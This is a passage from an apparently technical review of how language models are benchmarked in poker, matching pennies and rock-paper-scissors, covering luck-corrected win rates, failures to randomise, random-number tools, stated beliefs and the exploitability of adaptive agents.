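| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 | $72 |
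| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | ±9.6 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.5 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | ±15.0 | $34 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | ±3.3 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | ±17.8 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | ±29.9 | $3 |
| Always check or call | −241.1 | ±26.2 | |
| Random play | −284.9 | ±30.0 | |
| Always all-in | −380.6 | ±4.3 | |

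Provost and colleagues label all their published ± figures as standard deviations of the match, but for 13 of the 18 agents the figures are 1.96 times the standard error in the appendix, which makes them 95% margins. For the five GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 entries, they are the standard errors themselves, so those results look about twice as precise as they are. The table above gives 95% margins for every agent. It also uses the appendix's −60.9 for GPT-4o rather than the −64.9 in the main results, because the appendix figure agrees with the separate luck corrections.

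The improvement since GPT-4 is far larger than the noise. GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding every hand, while GPT-5.3 lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Reasoning also made a large difference, as GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 with reasoning switched off. The order at the top is less certain, because luck could explain the difference between any two of the first five entries. Separating GPT-5.3 from GPT-5.4 at their measured difference of 1.8 bb/100 would take about 136,000 hands each and cost roughly $80,000.

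Without the luck correction, the ranking would have been badly wrong. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 bb/100 in chips over its 5,000 hands. Averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible cards reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for good cards and 13.77 for actions by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 left −17.84. Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips, 20.94 bb/100, but had a corrected loss of about the same size.

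Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 mistook suited hands for unsuited ones, or the reverse, in about 2% of its deals, and the error usually persisted through the hand. GPT-4 sometimes made worse mistakes. It once saw three fives among the shared cards and concluded that both players held five of them. Provost and colleagues think that such errors explain only part of the gap to GTO Wizard AI.

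The card notation may have contributed to the suit errors. In all five printed examples, the second card is a spade, so the hand ends in "s", as in "Qd9s" for the queen of diamonds and nine of spades. Poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit, and the models repeated the hands in that form. Testing the models with the suits spelled out could show whether the notation causes the errors.

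### Later models and expert rules

Results from April and May 2026 continue the trend. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against GTO Wizard AI, first with a plain prompt and then with a set of rules written by experienced players. With the rules, a conventional program classified the cards and the betting so far, selected the relevant rules, and narrowed the choice to a few reasonable actions, from which the language model chose. The table shows the results converted to bb/100, with 95% margins. The plain-prompt figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the original benchmark.

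| Model | Plain prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 ± 4.9 | −5.7 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 5.5 | −8.7 ± 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 5.7 |
| Rules alone, no language model | | −13.2 ± 3.7 |

The rules clearly helped GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, the 49% reduction in losses that the paper reports could be due to luck. GPT-5.5 with the rules also did better than the rules alone, so the model contributed something. With a plain prompt, however, the strongest model only matched a program that always took the first action its rules allowed.

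Li and colleagues point out that all three assisted models lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. This is a fair comparison of results against one opponent, but it does not show that the models would beat Slumbot or that they are harder to exploit. Restricting a model to a few actions could even make it easier to predict.

### Mistakes that cost nothing in the test

GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only what Provost and colleagues call value mistakes, actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent. It misses the frequency mistakes described earlier.

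To see why, suppose the opponent plays an exact equilibrium strategy. Let $q^*(I,a)$ be the most the agent can earn on average after taking action $a$ in information state $I$, and let $d(I)$ be the probability that play reaches $I$. The agent's average loss is then

$$L(\pi) = \sum_I d(I) \sum_a \pi(a \mid I)\,\Big[\max_{a'} q^*(I,a') - q^*(I,a)\Big].$$

When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both earn the maximum, so the bracketed term is zero for each. The agent can choose between them in any proportion without changing its loss.

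Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds after the last card and the program bets 10. The agent holds a hand that beats only a bluff. At equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff, so calling wins 20 a third of the time and loses 10 otherwise, which averages to zero, the same as folding. An agent that always folds here loses nothing in the benchmark, although an equilibrium player would call half the time. An opponent who noticed this could bluff with every weak hand and take the 10 big blinds each time. The Kuhn poker agent from earlier had only this kind of weakness.

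Results against the benchmark's two simplest agents show how much exploitability the test can miss. A best response wins 75 bb/100 from an agent that always folds, and GTO Wizard AI won 64.6, or 86% of that. It probably won less because equilibrium play sometimes folds first, giving up the small blind. With these stacks, a best response wins 5,000 bb/100 from an agent that always checks or calls, as calculated earlier. GTO Wizard AI kept betting as it would against a strong player and won 241.1, less than 5% of that.

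Slumbot is a more realistic case. It lost only 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, but local best response, the one-move attacker described earlier, won 402 bb/100 against Slumbot's 2016 version. The two results involve different versions, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Still, GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 may be well below the most it could lose.

Provost and colleagues call language models "likely highly exploitable" because they seem to choose the best action for each hand separately and seldom randomize between actions. For example, when the other player opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An opponent who sees the re-raise can fold anything weaker.

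This is a reasonable inference, but they did not train an attacker or measure what one could win. Their evidence on mixing may also be limited. Over 5,000 hands, a player receives a particular suited combination, such as an ace and five of the same suit, only seven or eight times in each seat. If their charts of the models' opening play are based on those hands, the charts can show strong tendencies but not exact frequencies. A direct test would give the model the same decision many times.

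### Scoring fixed decisions

*PokerBench*, by Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, tests a model on 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the first shared cards and 10,000 after them. It compares the model's choices with those of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. No hands are played out, so the luck of the cards doesn't affect the score. GPT-4 chose the solver's action 53.55% of the time. With this many questions, the sampling margin is only about one percentage point, so the test can compare versions of a model quickly during training.

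The test does not measure how much a wrong answer costs. Folding a hand that is barely worth a call counts the same as folding an almost certain winner. The test also excludes the decisions where mixing actions matters most, because Zhuang and colleagues kept only situations where the solver takes one action more than half the time. They count that action as correct, so a model that always takes it can score 100%, even where the solver would do something else 49% of the time. The model would make no value mistakes in these situations but could still be highly predictable.

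The test's developers checked the scores by having versions of their own trained models play one another, and the versions with higher scores won more. This supports using the score to track progress within one family of models. It gives weaker support for comparing unrelated models, and no evidence of how models would fare against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

### Tournaments among language models

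Tournaments do include opponents who make mistakes and may adapt, but the results of small tournaments are mostly luck. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 won a five-day event with nine models. Each model played about 3,800 hands, according to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. With the standard deviation used earlier, the margin of error is about ±41 bb/100, which is eight times what a strong professional expects to win. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from two-player games.

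Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) compared 17 models over 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. A model's final chip count varied widely across five shuffles with the same seating, so Vals AI repeated the shuffles with different seatings and combined the finishing positions into a rating. GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Flash third. In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips among seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, but it ranked fifth on the average of nine skill scores.

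Kaggle's event in February 2026 included a three-day knockout for the top eight models, described in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). The full ranking came from the other part, the much larger set of matches that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed, in which each pair of models played 20,000 hands. GPT-5.2 finished first at +46.6 bb/100 and was the only model to win more than half its matches against every opponent. Gemini 3 Flash, third in the Vals AI ranking, came sixth.

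In matches this long, luck is a smaller problem than the choice of entrants. Much of Grok 4's winnings came from GPT-5 mini, which accounts for 68% of the four losing models' combined losses. Without GPT-5 mini, the average result of the other nine models would fall from +10.5 bb/100 to zero.

The rules also rewarded adaptation. Models played in blocks of 100 hands, could read the full history of the block, and saw both players' private cards after every hand. Their instructions were to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit the opponent. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, far more than any other model. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which won 17.6 bb/100, and Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 15.2 bb/100.

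Grok 4 lost 60.0 bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI, while the other two lost 22.3 and 30.1. Very aggressive play may win a lot against opponents who respond badly but lose heavily against one who responds well. The tests also differed in prompts, stack sizes and reasoning settings, and GTO Wizard AI's cards stayed hidden, so the reversal can't be attributed to the opponents alone.

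## Measuring a language model's strategy decision by decision

Match results show little about how a language model mixes its actions, so researchers also give it the same decision many times in separate conversations and count its answers. They use the counts to estimate its strategy at that decision, then calculate an opponent's best reply with simple arithmetic.

### What counts as the strategy

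A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities that depends on all the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how varied these draws are, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. The probability of a move therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the temperature, the tools the model can call and any record of earlier play it can read. Together these determine the strategy, so changing any of them can change it.

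*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) found that two models played Kuhn poker differently depending on the prompts. With one version of the prompts, Mistral Nemo made the same move in every situation, while OLMo 2 usually adjusted its move to the situation. With a later version, the two models swapped behaviors.

The prompt also determines which situations the model can tell apart. If two situations produce identical text, they are one information state for the model, even if the rules of the game distinguish them. The model may also play the same situation differently depending on how it is worded, so a tester has to measure each wording separately.

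### Estimating it from repeated answers

When a model answers with a single letter, the software that runs it can often report the probability of each letter directly. This doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because the final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, use the simplest alternative. They send the same prompt $m$ times and treat the share of replies choosing each action as its probability:

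$$\hat\pi(a \mid I) = \frac{n_a}{m},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of replies that chose action $a$. For a probability near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 replies, 15 with 40 and 4.5 with 480.

An exploiter takes whichever action did best against the sample, so its winnings on that sample look too high, just as the highest of several noisy attack scores does. If $\hat u(b)$ is the opponent's estimated payoff from action $b$, then

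$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b \hat u(b)\big] \;\ge\; \max_b \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(b)\big].$$

Suppose an agent picks between two moves at random with equal probability, so no opponent can predict its moves better than chance. In a sample of 10 replies, the more common move makes up 62% of the total on average. If an opponent bets on that move and is scored on the same 10 replies, it will seem to predict the agent correctly 62% of the time. With 40 replies, the figure is still 56%.

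The remedy is to choose the opponent's action using half the replies and score it on the other half. On average, the result is a lower bound on what a best response would win. It tends to be a little low because choosing from only half the replies sometimes selects the wrong action.

### Six models in matching pennies

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) applied this method to a game that economists had already studied with human players. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell below gives Row's prize and then Column's. The base prize $u$ was $10, $100 or $1,000 in imaginary money, and the multiplier $k$ was 2, 4 or 8.

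| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $ku$, $u$ | $u$, $2u$ |
| **Bottom** | $u$, $2u$ | $2u$, $u$ |

If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column earns $(2-p)u$ from Left and $(1+p)u$ from Right. These are equal only when $p = 1/2$, so Row must play Top half the time at equilibrium, whatever $k$ is. The same calculation with Row's payoffs shows that Column must play Left with probability $1/k$. A larger prize for Row should therefore change how Column plays but not how Row plays. Most people don't expect this, which makes the game a good test.

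Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt listed the payoffs and labelled the actions with neutral letters, but did not mention equilibrium or suggest randomising. When the models reasoned before answering, all six favoured the action with their own larger prize. At $k = 8$, they played Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies as Row, compared with 96% in the original experiment with people.

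If the Row player chooses Top 95% of the time, Column does best by always playing Right, which earns $(1 + 0.95)u = 1.95u$. This is 30% more than the $1.5u$ Column earns at equilibrium.

Column's gain equals Row's loss only at $k = 2$, where the two prizes in every cell add up to $3u$. At $k = 8$, Row earns $1.875u$ at equilibrium but only $1.05u$ against a Column player who always chooses Right. This loss of $0.825u$ is nearly twice Column's gain, because play never reaches the cell with the large prize. Foster's figures for opponents' gains therefore show how much a prepared opponent could profit, not exploitability in the strict sense used for poker.

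The models made these mistakes despite knowing the theory. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku at the two larger multipliers. In every one, the model worked out an equilibrium mix (with errors or gaps in three of Haiku's) and then argued for a single action. In many, the model chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability. In one reply, Gemma noted that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

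### Choices that only look random

At $k = 2$, where both moves are equally attractive, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts, so Gemma still played Top in 50% of its replies as Row, exactly the equilibrium share. The other five models did almost the same thing.

An opponent who knows the order of the list in Gemma's prompt can predict every move and earn $2u$ instead of $1.5u$, a gain of 33%. If a company secretly shuffled the list at random before each decision, Gemma's play at $k = 2$ would be at equilibrium and the opponent would gain nothing. The right way to group the replies therefore depends on what the opponent can find out. Foster calculated the opponent's gains separately for each wording, which assumes the opponent knows the wording.

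Other irrelevant details also affected models' choices when they answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. An opponent who can influence how an offer or a set of options is worded can exploit such habits.

### Following stated probabilities

A model can play a bad mix of actions because it chose the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the ones it chose. To test the second possibility alone, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one letter with probability $\pi$ and the other with probability $1-\pi$, for nine values of $\pi$ from 1/100 to 99/100.

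When the two letters had unequal probabilities, the models nearly always chose the more likely one. With reasoning, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini did so every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A poker player who behaved like this would never bluff in a situation that calls for bluffing one time in three. At $\pi = 1/2, the models chose the letter named in the instruction between 51% (Gemini) and 90% (Nemotron) of the time. Gemini's 51% was again an average across the two orders, 35% in one and 67% in the other.

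Raising the temperature was no substitute for a random draw. When the letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma without reasoning chose the more likely one in all 23,040 answers, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. In matching pennies, higher temperatures moved the frequency of each choice towards one half, whether or not that was the equilibrium. At $k = 8$, Gemma's share of Left as Column rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

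Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices over runs of ten decisions. At $\pi = 1/2$ this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%, but they got there by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent who saw the last move could therefore predict the next one. All 48 of Gemma's runs contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 runs out of 48. An opponent who counted Gemma's first nine choices could be certain of the tenth. Overall frequencies don't reveal these patterns, so if a model has a memory, its strategy has to be measured separately for each recent history.

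### Adding a random-number tool

In another round, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt let each model decide whether to use the tool and what to do with the number.

For stated probabilities, the six models called the tool in nearly every decision, and their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of this size.

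Results varied more in matching pennies. The gains in the table below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles, all prizes and all wordings. The opponent's action was chosen using one set of replies and scored on a separate set. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Top at $k=8$, no tool | Top at $k=8$, with tool | Decisions using the tool at $k=4$ and $8$ | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
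|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% [−7.3, 4.3] |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% [−1.9, 9.3] |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% [2.1, 5.8] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% [4.0, 9.2] |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% [8.9, 13.3] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% [10.1, 17.3] |

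Gemma could use the tool to randomise, and did so in 98% of its decisions at $k = 2$, where it had no preference between the moves, but in only 7% once Row's prize was larger.

Nemotron has a different fault. It used the tool to draw a number in 94% of decisions at the larger multipliers, and as Row it came close to an even mix. As Column at $k = 8$, though, it gave the tool the wrong probabilities and played Left 30.6% of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5%. A Row player who always plays Top earns about $3.1u$ against this mix, compared with $1.875u$ at equilibrium.

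Nemotron's 56.2% without the tool partly reflects the size of Row's large prize. With reasoning and a base prize of $100, Nemotron played Left 91% of the time at $k = 8$ when the prompt listed Left first. Row could then earn about $7.4u$, almost four times the equilibrium amount. The percentages measure an opponent's profit in these games, so they don't show how predictable a model is in general.

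Foster reports that the gains against Haiku and Luna with the tool are not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's, which is distinguishable from zero only because Foster collected four times as many replies per wording from Qwen. For an opponent who knew the exact probabilities, the upper limits on the gain are 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna. The tool clearly reduced what an opponent could win from both models, but either could still be exploitable.

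*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), an earlier experiment, did not require models to produce randomness themselves. Five models raced seven horses each, sending out one unused horse per round, and the faster horse won the point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every move, the software picked a horse at random and offered it to the model, which only had to accept. The weaker models mostly ignored the offer. The stronger ones accepted it much more often when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium, and otherwise sometimes used schemes of their own. All five models are now old, but Gemma seems to have failed in the same way when it did not use Foster's tool.

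### Finding the right probabilities

Matching pennies is a standard textbook game, and some models recognised this version. Gemini named the economists Goeree and Holt, who ran the original experiment, in 42% of its replies as Row at $k = 4$ with a base prize of $100. A model that gives the correct equilibrium for a familiar game may therefore have memorised it rather than calculated it.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the chance of recall by generating zero-sum payoff tables at random, with no names or story. The model, mainly Qwen3.5-9B, had to write out the probabilities for both players. It didn't have to carry them out, so the test isolates the calculation. For a payoff matrix $A$ and strategies $p$ and $q$, the score is NashConv divided by twice the range of the payoffs:

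$$\frac{\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j}{2(\max A - \min A)}.$$

An answer passes if its score is below 0.10. Two rock-paper-scissors players who both play 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors score 0.125 and fail. If one of them switches to the equilibrium, the pair scores 0.0625 and passes.

In the best of four attempts, the model passed on 34% of two-by-two tables, 18% of three-by-three tables and 2% of five-by-five tables. A simple rule that picks the single action with the best worst case passed on 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success on two-by-two tables from 34% to 10%.

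Training on tables with two or three actions per player helped with larger ones. After training on a solver's answers, the model passed on 61% of five-by-five tables. After training with only the exploitability score as a reward, it averaged 37% over three runs (58%, 40% and 14%). These figures count the best of four answers, but a user would get only one answer and have no solver to pick the best. On first answers alone, the figures were 33% and 21%.

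Even the trained models failed on nearly all tables with 12 actions per player. But the models trained on solver answers still passed about 95% of the time when Nie and colleagues expanded a three-by-three game to twelve-by-twelve by adding actions that a sensible player would never use. These models had apparently learned to discard useless actions but could not work out a mix among many useful ones. A standard linear-programming solver solves all of these games correctly.

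### Losing track of the situation

Games with several moves add another way to fail, because the right action depends on the cards and the earlier bets. Kingston and colleagues logged every decision that three models made in five small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, a four-card version of Goofspiel and a two-by-two version of Dark Hex. The models were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. All three are small and don't reason before answering, so the results are better evidence for the method than for how current leading models behave.

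In each game, each model played 1,000 hands against each of four opponents, and repeated this with ten different sets of deals. The opponents included one that always bets and one that plays an equilibrium strategy. A CFR+ solver, the kind used to solve limit hold'em, supplied the reference strategy for every decision.

Kingston and colleagues grouped decisions by which moves were legal and checked whether the model's choice ever changed within a group. At temperature zero, the data allowed this test for 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the solver's choice did change. In 10 of them, the model always made the same move when the same moves were legal. In Leduc poker, Mistral's move depended only on which moves were legal, not on the cards.

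This can lead to large losses. In Kuhn poker, a player 1 who bets with every card loses an average of one third of a chip per hand to a player 2 who folds the jack and calls with the queen and king. The exploitability of player 1's strategy is $1/3 - 1/18 = 5/18$, or about 0.278 chips per hand, which is two and a half times that of the flawed agent in the earlier example.

Part of the effect came from the temperature setting. At temperature 0.2, the number of combinations with a constant move fell from 16 to 5, of the 46 that could be tested. Adding a summary of earlier hands, with or without a transcript, also made the models' moves more varied in 9 of the 13 cases where there was room for a change. At temperature 0.2, only 4 cases met Kingston and colleagues' standard, instead of 9. The added variety may not mean that the models used the information. Any longer prompt might have disrupted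 a fixed pattern of moves, and Kingston and colleagues did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

A model can vary its moves and still play badly. Kingston and colleagues also compared how much value each model gave up with how much a random player would have. Across all memory settings at temperature zero, the models did clearly better than random play in 100 of 180 combinations and clearly worse in 39. These scores measure value against the solver's strategy, not exploitability.

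### Stated beliefs and the moves that follow

After each move, Kingston and colleagues used a separate call to ask the model for the probability of each thing its opponent might be hiding. They compared this stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, which gives the correct probabilities if the opponent plays the solver's strategy.

Take a player 2 in Kuhn poker who holds the queen and faces a bet. At the equilibrium described earlier, player 1 bets every king and a third of its jacks, so the correct belief is three quarters king and one quarter jack. The distance between two beliefs $b$ and $\mu$ is

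$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |b(x) - \mu(x)|,$$

the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal. A model that says 50% for each card is 0.25 away.

The models' average distances from the correct belief were between 0.250 and 0.288. This was better than treating every possibility as equally likely, which would have given about 0.34 or 0.35. But the models would have done better still, with average distances between 0.17 and 0.23, if they had kept the odds from the start of the hand and ignored everything the opponent did.

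The next step compared the model's move with its own belief. With the queen, folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against a jack and loses two against a king. A player who thinks the jack is 50% likely expects to break even by calling, so only calling fits that belief. At the correct belief of 25%, both moves lose one chip on average, so either would count as consistent.

The models' moves fitted their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. Where the models' moves mostly responded to the situation, Qwen's fitted its beliefs more often than chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral's by 17, while OLMo's did so 4 points less often than chance.

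In Kuhn poker, all three models played better than their stated beliefs would suggest. By the solver's values, 78% of Qwen's moves were as good as the best available, but only 63% fitted what it said about the opponent's card. For OLMo, the figures were 83% and 52%. Two moves are often equally good in equilibrium play, which raises the 78% and 83% figures, but the gap still suggests that the models did not base their moves on the beliefs they reported.

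Some of the mismatch may be an artifact of the prompts. The belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, while the move prompt described no opponent, so the two answers may concern different opponents. The reference belief is also wrong for three of the four opponents. For example, a model would be marked down for correctly learning nothing from a bet by the opponent that always bets.

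Kingston and colleagues withheld a belief score when there were fewer than 30 usable decisions, when the data were faulty, or when they could not show that the model responded to what it saw. A model failed the last check if it made the same move and stated the same belief across prompts with different correct beliefs. They kept 123 of 180 scores and published the reason for each omission. Withholding scores guards against models scoring well by accident. In Dark Hex, for example, Qwen got a perfect score for seeking useful information by repeating one fixed line of play.

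In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for language models' beliefs about their opponents in the models' internal activity. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions per player, against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. They then trained a linear formula to estimate those probabilities from each model's internal activity just before it moved. In about 95% of games, the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a best response to the opponent's true probabilities scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. Acting on the estimate would have closed 96.2% of the gap between that score and 100.

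The opponent's past moves were in the prompt, and a formula applied directly to that record estimated the opponent's mix of moves almost as well as one applied to the model's internal activity. A short program that counted moves and chose the best reply could therefore have done about as well. The result is still strong evidence that these models had the information they needed and failed to act on it. Adding the decoded estimate to the prompt changed their moves a good deal but did not consistently raise their earnings.

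Because the opponents never adapted, this experiment measures missed profit rather than exploitability. Sobotka and colleagues found one weakness that an adaptive opponent might use. The models' internal estimates responded correctly to new evidence in early rounds but too little in later ones. If an opponent established a pattern and then changed it, the model might be slow to adjust.

### Which faults a tool can remove

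These experiments separate four faults that a single win rate would combine.

| Fault | How to detect it | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equilibrium | Ask for the probabilities in an unfamiliar game | A solver |
| Failed randomising | State the probabilities and count the moves | A random-number tool |
| Lost state | Change the cards or bets and see whether the move changes | A program that tracks the game |
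| Belief not acted on | Compare the move with the best response to the stated belief | A program that chooses the move |

Each remedy addresses only the failure in its own row. A solver given the wrong cards solves the wrong hand, and GPT-5.3 misread suits in the poker benchmark, so current models can still make this kind of error. A solver's mix also doesn't help a model that never takes an action it should take one time in three. When the correct mix is known, Foster suggests giving the model both the probabilities and the tool, which worked in the stated-probability task.

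Making a model act on its beliefs can increase its exploitability. A best response is usually a single action, and an opponent who can work out the belief can predict that action. Kempinski and colleagues saw an extreme case in Colonel Blotto, a game where two players divide troops among battlefields. They used Llama-2-70B, now a very old model, to suggest strategies, and a separate program to simulate the results and refine the mix of strategies. When each new strategy responded only to the previous one, the program cycled, and the exploitability of its strategy reached 1, the maximum. Exploitability fell to 0.22 when each new strategy responded to a blend of all the earlier ones.

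Combining all four remedies would mean having software read the state, solve the game, draw a random number and make the move. The agent would then be about as hard to exploit as the solver, and the language model would have no part in choosing moves. That is sensible for games with known rules and payoffs. In a negotiation, someone first has to decide what the options are and what each is worth to both sides. If the language model does that, its mistakes carry over into the solver's answer.

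## Scoring agents that adapt to their opponents

An agent that remembers earlier rounds can profit from an opponent's habits, but the opponent can also exploit that memory. It can play badly in a regular way for a while to teach the agent a false pattern, then take advantage of how the agent responds. To measure this weakness, a tester has to treat the whole match as one long game.

Let a match last $T$ rounds, and let $h_t$ be the record of all moves before round $t$. The agent's strategy now gives a probability $\pi_1(a \mid h_t)$ for each action after every possible record. If $v_1^*$ is the value of one round and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' moves, exploitability per round is

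$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1^* - \frac{1}{T}\min_{\pi_2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(a_t, b_t)\Big].$$

The minimum covers opponents who lose on purpose early to win more later, so finding the best reply to each round separately isn't enough. The number of possible records also grows quickly, because each round of rock-paper-scissors can go nine ways. An agent that remembers ten rounds can face $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, different records.

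### Teaching a false pattern

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent counts the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats the most frequent one. If two moves are tied, it counters the one played more recently. Its first move is random, and in this example it is rock. The opponent starts by playing rock ten times to mislead the agent into expecting more rocks.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Opponent's points |
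|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 0 |
| 2–10 | rock | paper | −9 |
| 11–20 | scissors | paper | +10 |
| 21–30 | paper | rock | +10 |
| 31–1,000 | rock, scissors, paper in turn | scissors, paper, rock in turn | +970 |

The opponent finishes 981 points ahead. An opponent who knows the exact rule can skip the decoy and win every round after the first, for 999 points.

Counting the agent's moves would not reveal the problem. Over the match it plays rock 33.4% of the time, paper 34.2% and scissors 32.4%. An opponent who used only those percentages would win about 0.01 points a round, a hundredth of the points available.

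Economists call this rule fictitious play. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that it wrongly assumes the opponent's strategy never changes. Learners that keep regret low are safer, because over a long match they do almost as well as the best single move would have done. In a zero-sum game, that move earns at least the game value against any sequence of play, so the learner's average shortfall from that value shrinks as the match gets longer. The frequency-matching agent has no such guarantee, and it lost 981 points where always playing paper would have won one.

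An agent with low regret can still be exploited in a match of limited length. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) studies Hedge, a standard low-regret method that shifts probability towards moves that have done well. In games with two moves per player, the best way to exploit Hedge is to repeat a cycle of moves, except in a few rounds at the end.

### A pool of 43 programs

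Rock-paper-scissors has an obvious safe strategy, so the interesting question is how much an agent can win from flawed opponents without becoming easy to exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. The winner of the first competition, Iocaine Powder, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, works out replies that allow for the opponent second-guessing it, and uses whichever reply has done best so far. Greenberg, which won the second, adds more predictors.

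An agent plays 1,000-round matches against every program in the pool $P$ and receives two scores, in points per match:

$$\text{return}(\pi) = \frac{1}{43}\sum_{b \in P} u(\pi, b), \qquad \text{worst loss}(\pi) = \max_{b \in P}\,\big[-u(\pi, b)\big].$$

The aggregate score is the return minus the worst loss. The table's rows for Gemma 3 and for the code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the same pool.

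| Agent | Return | Worst loss | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Neural network trained on the pool | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Low-regret learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (language model) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
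| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Q-learning, ten rounds of memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| FREQBOT2 (frequency matching) | −341.7 | 999.0 | −1,340.7 |

FREQBOT2 follows the same basic rule as the agent in the worked example, and another program in the pool beat it by the full 999 points.

The language models predicted the opponent's next move from the record of the match, and the software then played the move that beats it. The models had no training for the task. Model size mattered a great deal, and the smallest Chinchilla model, with 400 million parameters, had a worst loss of 323.0. The low-regret learner shifted during each match towards whichever simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, would have done best.

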